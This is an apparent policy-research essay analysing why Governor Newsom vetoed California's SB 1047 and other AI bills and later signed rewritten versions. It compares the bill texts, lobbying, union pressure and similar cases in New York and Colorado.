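| September 29 | Newsom vetoes the bill |

Unofficial tallies differ slightly. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, gives the last Senate vote as 29–9. The difference is probably due to a member adding a vote afterward.

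Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber, or 27 votes in the Senate and 54 in the Assembly. SB 1047 had passed the Senate with enough votes for an override but was six short in the Assembly, where 15 members did not vote. The legislature has not overridden a veto in more than four decades, so Newsom could treat his decision as final for that year.

Opposition grew as the bill got weaker. One senator voted against it in May, and nine voted against a milder version in August. Four days after the Appropriations Committee approved the August amendments, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) praised them but still saw "substantial problems with the underlying construct of the bill". Better drafting would probably not have won over these critics in Congress, because they objected to the basic design.

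### What Newsom wrote

Newsom (2024) noted that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, then made three objections to the bill. First, he argued that covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized ones might prove just as dangerous. Second, he objected that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not it was used in a high-risk setting. Third, he said regulation needed a firmer basis in evidence about where AI was heading. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and promised to work with the legislature on another approach.

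Newsom's veto message doesn't mention cost, although the bill would have created a new state board and planned a computing cluster with no clear source of funding. He often cited cost in his 2024 vetoes. For example, his veto of SB 301, a bill on zero-emission vehicles, cited a $44.9 billion budget shortfall (California State Senate, *Senate Supplemental File*, 2024). He could have vetoed SB 1047 on the same grounds without discussing AI, so he seems to have wanted to make an argument about AI.

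The rival explanations should each have left something different in the record.

| Explanation | What to look for if it is right |
|---|---|
| Stated objection: the bill covered models by size when it should have covered risky uses | Newsom raises it with Wiener while the bill can still change, and signs bills on risky uses |
| Industry pressure | Companies with access to Newsom lobby him before the veto, and he gives way on other bills too |
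| Worry about the state's economy | He says so before the veto, whoever is asking |
| National ambition | He sides with whichever group matters more to a presidential campaign |
| Preference for federal action | He tells the state to wait for Congress |
| Doubt about the evidence | He questions whether the harms are real, and asks for research |

### The stated objection

Newsom's point about small models had some merit. From 2027, the June version would have let a state body change the computing threshold, but only the legislature could have changed the $100 million floor. The bill would not have covered a cheap model, even one that could help someone make a weapon.

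But the bill's exclusion of smaller models probably didn't decide the veto. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who supported the bill, was sure that removing the size limit would not have made Newsom more likely to sign. Opponents had spent months warning that the bill would hurt small developers, and Newsom himself had worried about a chilling effect less than two weeks before the veto. Mowshowitz thought the real reason was concern for the industry, successful lobbying, presidential ambition, or some mixture of these. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, based on anonymous sources among the supporters, reported that nobody opposed the bill for doing too little about small models.

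Newsom's critics gave less attention to his other objection, that the bill should have regulated uses. *Gavin Newsom vetoes SB 1047*, a forum discussion, pointed out that the veto message gives several reasons and that "too weak" is a poor summary of them. Opponents had made the argument about uses since at least July, when Fortune (2024) reported that they wanted lawmakers to focus on how people use models instead of the models themselves. The strongest version of the argument is that a model answering customer service questions does not need the same precautions as one helping to run a power grid, even if it is the same model.

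Supporters replied that this misses the danger the bill was about. They argued that a terrorist who adapts a powerful model will not comply with California's rules on uses, so the state has to act before the developer releases the model. This is a strong argument about catastrophic risk, but it doesn't show that Newsom was insincere, since he may just have been wrong.

Newsom's behavior before the veto is better evidence. Wiener told KQED that the governor's office did not engage with him as the bill moved through the legislature. Wiener had reason to complain, but Newsom had handled another technology bill differently. *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (Los Angeles Times, 2024) reports that in his veto message on a driverless-truck bill, released the day before, Newsom said he had offered several amendments that the sponsors had not accepted. If regulating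 by size was the main obstacle in SB 1047, we would expect him to have offered amendments to that bill too. His silence is more puzzling under Cameron's theory, because a private threat in July could have won changes without a veto.

Newsom's other decisions fit his argument about uses better. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) quotes a lawyer who counted 17 AI bills that Newsom signed that year, on subjects such as deepfakes and the labeling of AI content. None of them put heavy duties on the developers of general models. The year's main bill on risky uses, which targeted discrimination by AI, failed before it reached him. KQED's *How California Lawmakers' AI Bills Could Set a New Code of Conduct* reports that Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI opposed it, along with nearly 100 companies in other industries. Some of these opponents had told Newsom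 to regulate uses.

### Pressure from the industry

Jacobin, a socialist magazine, made the simplest case for industry pressure as the explanation for the veto. *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* argues that the companies dislike regulation, especially liability, but can't say so openly, so they make other arguments, often against outdated versions of the bill. This would explain why the amendments won over so few opponents, but it explains the companies' behavior better than it explains Newsom's veto.

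*Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, describes the opponents' ties to the governor. Andreessen Horowitz hired Jason Kinney, a confidant of Newsom's, as a lobbyist. Ron Conway, an investor with stakes in several AI companies and close ties to Newsom, reportedly worked hard to kill the bill. According to Astral Codex Ten, Conway had also given $200,000 to Newsom's campaign against a 2021 recall, and more than half a dozen other technology executives and investors gave over $100,000 each. The industry explanation therefore easily passes its hoop test, since opponents had access to the governor and used it before he decided.

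The spending records provide much less evidence of lobbying against SB 1047 than the headlines suggested. Google reported spending $10.7 million on lobbying in California from July to September 2024, the largest quarterly total in a decade. But CalMatters found that $9.75 million went to two associations that ran advertisements against bills to make technology platforms pay for journalism. That leaves less than $1 million for everything else, and LAist's *Why no one spent more than Google to lobby California officials* (2024) reports that the filing covered more than 30 bills, the governor's office and several agencies. Meta spent nearly $366,000 on all its state lobbying that quarter. Wiener himself said of Google's effort against SB 1047, "It was not a tidal wave of activity."

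Newsom has not always done what technology companies asked. In the month he vetoed SB 1047, he signed SB 976, which limits "addictive feeds" for children, despite opposition from NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress, whose members include Meta, Google, Amazon and Apple. The industry was also divided over SB 1047. Elon Musk, who owned the AI company xAI, supported it. Anthropic, which had negotiated some of the amendments, did not fully endorse it.

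Nobody outside the governor's office knows what lobbyists said to Newsom, so the wording of his veto message is worth checking. He wrote that a federal institute was working to "guard against demonstrable risks to public safety". Lofgren's August 7 letter, published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), contains the same seven words. This is a much better match than Governor Hochul's "one-size-fits-all", because "demonstrable" is an unusual word to use there. Lofgren addressed the letter to Wiener, but Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, linked to it in a statement against the bill (copy on Longterm Wiki). In his remarks on September 17, Newsom had also contrasted demonstrable risks with hypothetical ones, as the letter does throughout.

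Unless both texts took the phrase from an earlier document, somebody who worked on the veto message had probably read Lofgren's letter. The shared phrase is nearly conclusive evidence that her arguments reached Newsom, but it doesn't show that they changed his mind, since a staff member looking for reasons to support a decision he had already made could have copied it too.

The phrase came from a member of Congress, which also complicates the industry explanation. Transformer describes Google as a major donor to Lofgren, and Lofgren and Eshoo wrote that their committee's staff consult industry as well as academics. Companies' arguments may therefore have reached Newsom partly through Lofgren. In turn, the joint veto request from NetChoice (2024) and its allies quotes the House Democrats' letter to Newsom, so the two documents are not independent evidence.

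### Worry about the state's economy

Newsom said on September 17 that he did not want California to lose its lead in AI. "We dominate this space," he told a technology conference in San Francisco, and signing the wrong bills could have "a profound impact" on the state's competitiveness, according to Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He's Concerned About 'Chilling Effect' of AI Bill* (2024). This is the clearest statement of a motive from before the veto, but in his veto message he reduced this concern to a boast about the 32 companies and a clause about curtailing innovation.

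California had good reason to care about the technology industry's opposition, because a few wealthy residents pay much of the state's income tax, and the amount rises and falls with technology shares. White and Korte (2024), in Politico's *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort*, quote Kim-Mai Cutler, an investor active in San Francisco politics, who thought Newsom was unlikely to sign a bill with so much local opposition from the industry that causes the largest swings in that revenue.

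Newsom might have vetoed SB 1047 out of worry about the economy even if nobody had campaigned against it, whereas a veto caused by pressure from opponents would not have happened without their campaign. But the campaign also made the economic argument. SIIA's *Request for Veto of SB 1047* (2024), sent on behalf of the trade associations on August 30, said the bill would "hurt the California economy", so by September nobody could tell whether Newsom was stating his own worry or repeating theirs.

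Days before the veto, Newsom told the Los Angeles Times that the decision on a bill like this "depends on who the last person on the call was". He may have been joking, but a governor who had settled the question on economic grounds in the spring would be less likely to say it. The remark also suggests that supporters had a chance, which fits badly with White and Korte's description of the veto as one of his least surprising decisions of the year.

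### Why companies could not stop it earlier

The bill's path through the legislature is some evidence against the view that technology companies control Sacramento. Butler and Miller found that lobbying works mainly by keeping bills off the agenda, yet SB 1047 got through six committees, including both Appropriations committees and their suspense files. *Why didn't industry succeed in killing SB1047*, a forum post written before the veto, says its writer would have expected the bill to die in the first three committees. It suggests that companies may have less power than people assume, or more power in Washington than in state capitals. Perhaps they noticed the bill too late, or Wiener was unusually good at building coalitions, or the bill was too mild to be worth fighting early.

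Part of the answer is that some opponents mobilized late. Lofgren wrote in August that she had not expected the bill to move quickly, and OpenAI hired its first Sacramento lobbyist only that spring. But the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations were already on record against the bill in June, when the Assembly's privacy committee approved it 8–0.

The companies may also have been relying on Newsom. White and Korte report that critics put more of their hopes in him with each vote. As in Connecticut's Senate, some members may have voted yes because they expected someone else to stop the bill, so the 48 votes may overstate its support. Opponents also won concessions in the legislature, where Wiener gave up much of the bill's enforcement before the final votes.

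The legislature's passage of SB 1047 is strong evidence against the claim that the industry can stop any bill it opposes, but much weaker evidence about why Newsom vetoed it. He is responsible for the state budget, raises money nationally, and was the last person opponents had to persuade, so a campaign that failed with the 120 legislators could still have worked on him.

### Ambition, Congress and doubt

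One possible explanation for the veto is that Newsom had presidential ambitions. Catie Stewart, a consultant who had worked for Wiener, told White and Korte that angering technology donors is "a scary thing" for anyone planning to run for president. But the bill was popular. Brice (2024), in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, cites a YouGov poll in which nearly 80 percent of voters nationally supported it. A poll of Californians that both sides helped to word found 62 percent in favor and 25 percent against. An ambitious governor could have signed the bill to please voters or vetoed it to please donors, so ambition doesn't strongly predict either choice. The timing also weakens this explanation a little, because Kamala Harris was the Democratic nominee that September and, as KQED noted, Newsom's own plans were presumably on hold.

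The polls do help explain the veto message. In Groseclose and McCarty's model, a governor who vetoes a popular bill risks making his views look further from voters' than he would like. Newsom reduced that risk by saying that he wanted a broader law and had signed 17 others. We would expect much the same message whether he was protecting donors, protecting the economy or following his own judgment, so we can learn little about his motive from its sympathetic tone.

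Deference to Congress is the weakest of the explanations for the veto. OpenAI had asked Newsom to leave AI safety to the federal government, and Lofgren and Eshoo had told the Assembly speaker, with a copy to Newsom, that states should defer to Congress on the subject. Newsom could easily have adopted this argument, with support from members of his own party. Instead he wrote that "A California-only approach may well be warranted". He may have wanted to protect the state laws he had just signed, but he probably wouldn't have volunteered that sentence if he thought Congress should act first. On the day of the veto, House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024) still repeated that AI safety is a federal matter.

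Newsom may have vetoed SB 1047 because he doubted the evidence for the risks it addressed. He had publicly weighed demonstrable risks against hypothetical ones, and with the veto he announced an expert group to study safeguards. The group included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had campaigned against the bill and whose startup had raised $230 million. Choosing her is consistent with wanting expert advice, and also with giving opponents a say in the next bill.

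The political scientist Thad Kousser of the University of California, San Diego, gave KQED the most charitable version of this explanation. In his account, few people in Sacramento could predict what SB 1047 would do to the industry, and with so many voices warning of harm, officials may have decided that "maybe the safer step is just vetoing". This explanation doesn't require bad faith, and it fits both Newsom's joke about the last caller and his request for more study. But the number of warnings that reached Newsom depended on how hard companies had worked to produce them, so lobbying could have decided the outcome even if he honestly believed he was being careful. This is the same borrowed argument as in the A3411 case, except that Newsom may have had no way to check whether it was sound.

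Kohler and Klaus, who take the disagreement more seriously than most commentators, think the two sides shared the same aims but differed over how likely and how soon the harms were. They also think unfamiliar legal language and unnecessary provisions in the first version helped make the bill a target for criticism. If so, later revisions could not undo the damage. The voting record gives this only limited support, because the version with the perjury penalties met almost no resistance in the Senate.

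### A governor who said it was bad for business

Virginia's HB 2094 regulated uses of AI, as Newsom had recommended, but Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it on March 24, 2025. The bill would have required companies that built or used AI for important decisions, such as hiring and lending, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Youngkin, a Republican, objected that its "rigid framework" did not suit a fast-moving industry and that it would burden startups and small firms. He also argued that existing laws covered discrimination.

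There is less reason to doubt Youngkin's explanation than Newsom's. It matched his party's usual position, and he could not run for reelection because Virginia bars governors from serving consecutive terms. Democrats controlled the legislature and had passed the bill by narrow margins. In Groseclose and McCarty's terms, they might have welcomed a veto they could campaign on that November. Newsom had more to gain by appearing to share the goals of SB 1047 because his own party had sent him the bill.

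Youngkin gave the same reasons as technology companies, so his reasons may have come from lobbyists even if they are believable. Still, his veto shows that a governor who worries about his state's technology sector may veto a bill even if it targets risky uses. A sponsor who took Newsom's 2024 veto message literally and wrote such a bill would have had little assurance that Newsom would sign it.

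### What 2024 leaves open

Based on the 2024 record, I think economic worry and industry pressure explain the veto much better than the alternatives do, and Kousser's account of a cautious governor plausibly combines the two. Newsom's objection to regulating models by size looks like a justification for a decision he had made on other grounds. His objection that the bill ignored how models are used may have been sincere. AI companies had been asking for protection since the spring, so the evidence can't show whether he protected them because they asked or would have done so anyway.

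Researchers can test parts of this against later bills, starting with SB 53, the successor that Newsom signed in 2025. They could test the rest with the reports that state agencies normally send the governor on each bill that reaches him, recommending that he sign or veto it. Like the missing legal advice on A3411, the reports on SB 1047 would show whether the governor's own staff had recommended signing or had themselves raised the objection about uses. California law lets a departing governor restrict access to many records for decades but makes an exception for files on enrolled bills, meaning bills that both chambers have passed, so researchers should be able to ask the State Archives for the SB 1047 file once Newsom leaves office.

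## What changed when a governor signed a version of a bill he had vetoed?

When a sponsor brings back a vetoed bill, researchers get a rough experiment, because the same governor decides on two texts about the same subject a year or so apart. The differences between the texts help show what he couldn't accept the first time. Governor Newsom has made several such pairs of decisions. He vetoed SB 1047 and signed its successor, SB 53, exactly one year later. In September 2026 he signed laws on the firing of workers by software and the risks of chatbots, two subjects on which he had vetoed AI bills in 2025.

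For each objection in the veto message, the researcher finds the clause the governor criticized and checks whether the later bill removed, softened or kept it. The researcher also notes cuts the governor never publicly asked for, because they may point to objections he left out of the message. The researcher then lists what else changed between the two decisions, such as who supported the bill, how voters felt about the subject, and what office the governor wanted next.

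Each stated objection can be put to a hoop test. If it was the reason for the veto, the governor should not sign a later version that leaves the problem in place, unless something else has changed his mind. Passing the test proves little, because sponsors read veto messages and will usually fix whatever the governor complained about, whether or not he meant it. A signature is therefore more informative when the problem remains in the bill than when it has been fixed.

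### When sponsors send back the same bill

On October 13, 2025, Newsom vetoed bills on insurance coverage for menopause, farmworkers' heat illness and nursing degrees. He had vetoed a similar version of each the year before, according to his messages in the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2025). He called the heat and nursing bills "nearly identical" to the earlier ones, and complained that the menopause bill had come back "despite my call for a more tailored solution". These cases suggest Newsom stands by an objection when neither the text nor the politics has changed much. They don't show how often he does so, because a bill he signed the second time would not appear among the vetoes.

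Newsom could also deal with a fixable defect without a veto. That same day he signed a bill strengthening the state's AI Transparency Act, which helps people tell whether content came from AI, and asked legislators to fix its technical problems in 2026, before it took effect. He did the same with a bill on checking the ages of people who use apps. A year later, Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) listed another update to the Transparency Act among his signings. So when Newsom vetoed a bill over a clause or two, he passed up a less drastic remedy, much as Governor Hochul did with A3411.

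Cost was probably not an unstated reason for Newsom's 2025 vetoes of AI bills. He included the same passage about the state's "challenging fiscal landscape" in many of his veto messages from the same month, but not in those for the bills on automated firing and children's chatbots.

### SB 53 kept the size threshold

Newsom's best-known complaint about SB 1047 was that it covered AI models according to their size. SB 53, which Senator Wiener also wrote, still does so and uses the same computing threshold, but it replaces the training-cost test with a test of the company's size.

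| Provision | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million to train | Over 10^26 operations, with the heaviest duties only for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue |
| Different rules for risky uses | No | No |
| Safety plan | Write one and follow it | Publish one and follow it |
| Duty to take reasonable care against catastrophe | Yes | No |
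| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Yearly outside audits | Required from 2026 | Not required |
| Reports of serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblower protection and planning for CalCompute | Yes | Yes |

Newsom's two objections to the design of SB 1047 fail the hoop test because SB 53, which he signed, still leaves out cheap, specialized models and still doesn't account for how people use large ones. SB 53 does require the state's technology department to recommend updates to the definitions every year, which partly addresses his objection about small models but not the one about use.

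Wiener instead dropped the reasonable-care standard, the shutdown requirement and the audits, the duties that could have cost developers the most. Newsom had not singled out these duties in his veto message, but companies had spent much of 2024 fighting legal liability. Comparing the two bills therefore strengthens the case that the size threshold did not decide the veto, and makes the burden of the duties a more likely cause.

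There are two reasonable ways to defend Newsom's decisions as consistent. A badly drawn threshold matters less when companies that cross it must publish a document than when they risk a lawsuit, so he could have disliked the threshold both times and minded it less in 2025. He may also have learned something from the expert group he announced with the veto, which reported in June 2025. The group judged computing power the most workable of the cost-based thresholds, though better in combination with other measures, and favored transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Wiener then rebuilt SB 53, originally a bill about whistleblowers and CalCompute, around those ideas. That answered Newsom's third objection, the lack of evidence, though he had chosen the experts who supplied it.

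The politics had also changed. Anthropic fully endorsed SB 53, and the industry's resistance was milder than in 2024. The outcome fits Cameron's theory of veto bargaining, but the same outcome would be likely if companies had simply won the argument over liability.

Newsom's views kept changing after that. On September 18, 2026, he ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). Later that month he told reporters, "We have to do a lot more in the absence of federal leadership", and left open the possibility of a special legislative session on AI (ABC News, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks*, 2026). A governor whose views are changing this fast may sign a bill he sincerely rejected in an earlier year, even if its text is the same.

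### The No Robo Bosses Act

SB 7, the No Robo Bosses Act of 2025, would have restricted how employers use automated systems to manage their workers. Senator Jerry McNerney sponsored it in the legislature, and the state's labor federation backed it. The bill barred employers from relying solely on such a system to discipline or fire someone, and from using customer ratings as a system's main input. It also required written notice to every worker whom a system would foreseeably and directly affect, according to the California Legislature's floor analysis, *SB 7*.

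Newsom made three objections in his veto message, which appears in the California State Senate's *Governor's Vetoes* (2025). He wrote that the bill put "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools". He thought the ban on customer ratings took away a useful way to reward good employees. He also wanted to see how well forthcoming rules from the state's privacy agency worked before adding a new law.

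McNerney introduced the successor, SB 947, on February 2, 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB947* (2026). Legislative staff did the first half of the clause-by-clause comparison in June, when the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026) quoted Newsom's first two objections and listed what McNerney had done about them. A researcher can do the second half by comparing the June version of the bill with the law Newsom signed, which GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces.

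| Provision | What happened to it in SB 947 | In the 2025 veto message? |
|---|---|---|
| Notice to workers and applicants before a system is used | Gone by June 2026 | Yes |
| Ban on customer ratings as the main input | Gone in mid-June 2026 | Yes |
| Wait for the privacy agency's rules | No wait | Yes |
| Coverage of contractors | Gone after June | No |
| Ban on predicting workers' behavior to make decisions about them | Gone after June | Not by name |
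| Worker's right to a copy of the data used | Reduced after June to a right to a description | No |
| Human investigation of a system's recommendation | Reduced after June to corroboration by a human | No |
| Workers' right to sue and to appeal | Gone by the final text | No |

McNerney resolved the first two objections, but he resolved the second one late. The early June version of the bill, described in Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 947* (2026), still banned the use of customer ratings in this way, eight months after Newsom had objected to the ban. The Senate had already approved the bill 29–9. If the sponsors had thought that political pressure alone would get Newsom's signature, they would have had little reason to give up the ban in the Assembly.

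In June, SB 947 was stricter than SB 7 in one respect, because it barred employers from acting on a recommendation that a human reviewer had failed to corroborate. That rule survived into law. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce complained that the new bill "undoes many amendments taken in SB 7". Dozens of organizations still opposed the bill, including winegrape growers, school administrators, Uber and Lyft, and the California Hospital Association still recorded its opposition after Newsom signed. The companies got much of what they wanted, but not all of it.

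The last cuts are the most puzzling because nothing in the veto message called for them. The signed law lets the human who checks a firing decision use the same data that the system used, which is a weak check if the data are wrong. The definitions no longer include contractors, but one enforcement clause still mentions "deactivation", the term for cutting off a gig worker's account, which suggests that somebody removed contractors in a hurry. Either legislators needed the cuts to pass the bill, or the governor's office asked for them in private. The Assembly vote rose from 45–17 for SB 7 to 53–14 for SB 947, which fits the first possibility, but the Senate's final vote barely changed, from 28–9 to 28–10.

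Newsom's third objection is the useful one for testing what caused the 2025 veto, because SB 947 did not resolve it. The privacy agency's rules on automated decisions do not bind businesses until January 2027, so in September 2026 nobody could have assessed how well they worked. The law leaves those rules in force alongside its own, but it did not wait for their results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Newsom would have signed at this point only 10 percent of the time if he had needed to see the results, and 60 percent of the time if he hadn't. His signature would then count 6 to 1 against the idea that this objection decided the 2025 veto.

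### The unions' offer

On February 4, 2026, two days after McNerney introduced SB 947, national and state labor leaders held a news conference in Sacramento. Bloomberg Government's *Unions From Early Primary States Heap Pressure on Newsom Over AI* (2026) reports that officials from Nevada and other states with early presidential primaries took part. They said Newsom would have to get tougher on AI if he wanted their support for a run in 2028. Mountain View Voice (2026) reported that the president of Iowa's labor federation told him to expect questions in Iowa about his record.

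The unions settled on a slate of nine bills. In a September letter to Newsom, Liz Shuler, president of the national AFL-CIO, called them "a floor to protect workers from the worst abuse of AI", according to Lost Coast Outpost's *On AI, Newsom Gives Labor Only Some of What It Demanded* (2026). Newsom visited South Carolina, an early primary state, that month. On September 30 he signed the last of seven bills from the slate, including SB 947, and vetoed two that would have protected health care workers.

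This is better evidence of political pressure than there is for most AI bills. Before the decision, the unions stated publicly what they wanted and what they would give in return, and Newsom then did most of what they wanted. Johnson reports that Newsom had vetoed several union-backed AI bills the year before. The pressure explanation easily passes its hoop test.

Seven out of nine is not a high rate, however. At the 13 percent veto rate of one recent year, he would sign about eight of nine ordinary bills (9 × 0.87). His many vetoes of union bills in 2025 are harder to explain. If he had been willing to do anything for the unions' support, he would probably have signed the last two bills as well, though a governor may reasonably think that seven is enough. The AFL-CIO was not offering its support in advance either. Its spokesman told Johnson that it was too soon to discuss an endorsement.

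A change in public opinion probably mattered less. Unions cited a Gallup poll in which 80 percent of Americans wanted rules to protect them from AI, even if progress slowed, but San Jose Inside's *Union Leaders Tell Newsom to Regulate AI if He Wants to Be President* dates the poll to September 2025, before Newsom vetoed SB 7. Voters may have come to care more about the issue since then. A Pew poll from August 2026 found that losing jobs was the main reason Americans gave for worrying about AI, according to Lost Coast Outpost, and a series of incidents in which AI systems broke into computer networks had put the subject in the headlines.

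Two questions help separate the effect of the text from the effect of the politics: whether Newsom would have signed SB 7 in 2026, and whether he would have signed SB 947 in 2025. McNerney and the unions evidently doubted the first, since they gave up provisions they wanted. The second is possible, but he had said he wanted to wait for the privacy rules, and he faced no public demand from unions in the primary states. Most likely, political pressure made him want a bill on automated firing and the rewriting made this one he could defend, so he would not have signed without both. The evidence for this is suggestive at best. Dated messages between McNerney's staff and the governor's office in July and August 2026 would test it, because they should show who asked for the last round of cuts.

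### Children and chatbots

AB 1064, another of Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's bills, would have banned companion chatbots for anyone under 18 unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of certain harmful behavior, such as encouraging self-harm or holding sexual conversations. Newsom vetoed it in October 2025. According to the California State Assembly, he wrote that its restrictions were so broad that they might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" for minors, who he thought needed to learn to use AI safely.

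The objection has some merit. A chatbot generates a new reply each time, so a company can make harmful answers rare but can hardly prove that its product is incapable of giving one. A cautious company might have barred minors instead. But Newsday (2025) reported that the technology industry had also argued that the bill was too broad and would take away useful tools such as AI tutors, so the governor may have borrowed this argument too.

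The best comparison for AB 1064 is SB 243, by Senator Steve Padilla, which Newsom signed hours before the veto on the same day. SB 243 requires companion chatbots to remind minors every three hours that the chatbot is not human, and to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. The governor, the year and the political climate were identical, so the text of the two bills must account for most of the difference in their fate. But the text may not have mattered to Newsom for the reasons he gave. James Steyer, the head of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, told reporters that SB 243 had been "heavily watered down after major Big Tech industry pressure", and OpenAI praised the law. SB 243 doesn't ban chatbots for minors and is also acceptable to companies, so this comparison can't easily separate Newsom's stated reasons from industry pressure.

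Newsom promised in his veto message to work with legislators on another bill in 2026. Kuang reports that he signed 13 bills on children and technology on September 10, 2026. According to ABC News, a law from the same month requires chatbot operators to assess their products' risks before release. His promise therefore looks sincere. This requirement also leaves chatbots available to minors, so it avoids the problem Newsom had named.

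Even so, the politics had shifted enough to leave the cause unclear. After the veto, Common Sense Media, which had sponsored AB 1064, began preparing a ballot measure on children and AI, and OpenAI proposed a rival one. The two combined their efforts in January 2026. When a leading company and a leading critic back the same approach, a governor can sign it into law whether he cares most about children's access to AI, the industry's wishes or the voters. A 2026 law that companies still opposed when he signed it would have been a much better test.

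### New York's version of the same bargain

Governor Hochul reached a similar result on AI safety without a veto. In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, sponsored by Assembly member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes. Hochul signed it that December, after the sponsors agreed to a chapter amendment that replaced much of the text.

As passed, the RAISE Act applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. It barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The agreed version follows California's SB 53 closely. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, drops the release ban, and caps the fines at $1 million and $3 million. Developers must still report serious incidents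 within 72 hours, much sooner than SB 53 usually requires, and the deal added an oversight office in the state's financial regulator.

A negotiated rewrite is in some ways better evidence than a vetoed bill and its successor. The two texts are months apart instead of a year, and the governor insisted on the second, so the changes are close to a list of her demands. Hochul had complained that the bill was not specific enough, but adding detail would have met that complaint without cutting the maximum fines by 90 percent. In both states, the signed version kept the size threshold and dropped the duty that exposed developers to the most legal risk, which suggests that the governors objected more to the burden than to which developers had to bear it.

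These two findings are not independent, because SB 53 was already law when Hochul negotiated, and its text gave her a ready-made substitute that companies had accepted. President Trump had also signed his order against state AI laws about a week before the deal, so a milder law may have looked safer for reasons unrelated to its drafting or to lobbyists.

### The pairs side by side

| First bill and successor | Governor's objection | Text changed | Politics changed | Verdict |
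|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 and SB 53 | Covered models by size and ignored their uses | Size test stayed; care duty, shutdown and audits went | Expert report; milder company opposition | Size did not decide the veto; the weight of the duties may have |
| SB 7 and SB 947 | Unfocused notices; ban on customer ratings; privacy rules on the way | First two cured, third not; contractors and lawsuits also went | Union support for 2028 at stake; Newsom's last year | Text and politics were probably both needed |
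| AB 1064 and the chatbot laws of 2025 and 2026 | Might keep minors off chatbots altogether | Disclosure and risk assessment instead of a ban | OpenAI and the bill's sponsor joined forces | Fits the objection and industry pressure equally well |
| RAISE Act, as passed and as amended | Too little specificity | Release ban went; fines fell by 90 percent; size test stayed | California's law as a model; federal threat | Governor wanted lighter duties, not just clearer ones |

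In every row, the signed bill is weaker than the vetoed one in at least one way that the governor had not publicly asked for. Researchers who read only the veto messages would have missed this, as would sponsors who treated the messages as complete lists of the changes needed.

### Why the pairs can mislead

Three pairs from California and one from New York are too few to support a rule about governors, especially since the same governor decided three of them. Other pairs exist. In October 2025, for example, Newsom vetoed SB 11, on AI imitations of real people, because it required a link to a legal warning wherever users type their requests (California State Senate prints the message). In September 2026 he signed an update to the civil and criminal laws against impersonation. If the new law does not require such a link and was not part of the unions' slate, it would be a clearer comparison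 than SB 947, since fewer other things would have changed.

Newsom's approaching departure complicates any explanation of why he signed a bill in 2026. A governor in his last year can't veto a tolerable bill in the hope of signing a weaker one the next year, so he should sign any bill he prefers to no law. This would have given Newsom a reason to sign more bills in 2026 even if the bills, lobbyists and unions had stayed the same.

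Sponsors are also more likely to revive a vetoed bill when they know what the governor wants, or when they think the politics has turned in their favor, as the unions did in February 2026. The pairs of vetoed and signed bills therefore overstate how often rewriting a vetoed bill works. They leave out bills whose sponsors gave up after one veto, some of which may have met an objection that no amendment could have fixed.

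## Was Colorado's AI law undone by its drafting or by business opposition?

California's sponsors rewrote vetoed bills until the governor would sign them, but Colorado's legislators rewrote their AI law after it was signed. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed SB 24-205 in May 2024, making Colorado the first state to regulate how companies in every industry use AI for important decisions about people. Legislators spent two years trying to change the law, delayed it once, and replaced it about seven weeks before it would have taken effect.

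Business groups say the law was unworkable as written, while its defenders say the technology industry wore down the legislature. Legislators wrote four texts on the same subject in two years, and lobbyists had to report their positions on each, so a researcher can see which objections went away when the text changed.

The 2024 law covered "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that make, or are a "substantial factor" in making, a "consequential decision" about someone's job, loan, housing or health care. Companies that build these systems (developers) or use them (deployers) had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which is unlawful treatment of people based on traits such as race, sex or age. They also had to report discrimination risks to the attorney general. Deployers had to run a risk management program, assess each system's impact, tell people when a system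 was helping to make a decision about them, and let them appeal the decision.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 10 to May 8, 2024 | Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez introduces SB 24-205, and both chambers pass it |
| May 17, 2024 | Polis signs it "with reservations", to take effect on February 1, 2026 |
| April 28 to May 5, 2025 | Rodriguez introduces SB 25-318 to soften the law, then moves to postpone it indefinitely, which the committee does, 5–2 |
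| Early May 2025 | Representative Brianna Titone, a sponsor of the law, talks a last-minute delay to death |
| August 21 to 26, 2025 | In a special session, legislators fail to agree on changes and delay the law to June 30, 2026 (House 48–14, Senate 29–3) |
| October 2025 to March 2026 | Polis's working group negotiates a replacement |
| April 2026 | The AI company xAI sues to block the law, and the Justice Department joins the suit |
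| May 1 to 14, 2026 | The legislature passes SB 26-189 (Senate 34–1, House 57–6), and Polis signs it |

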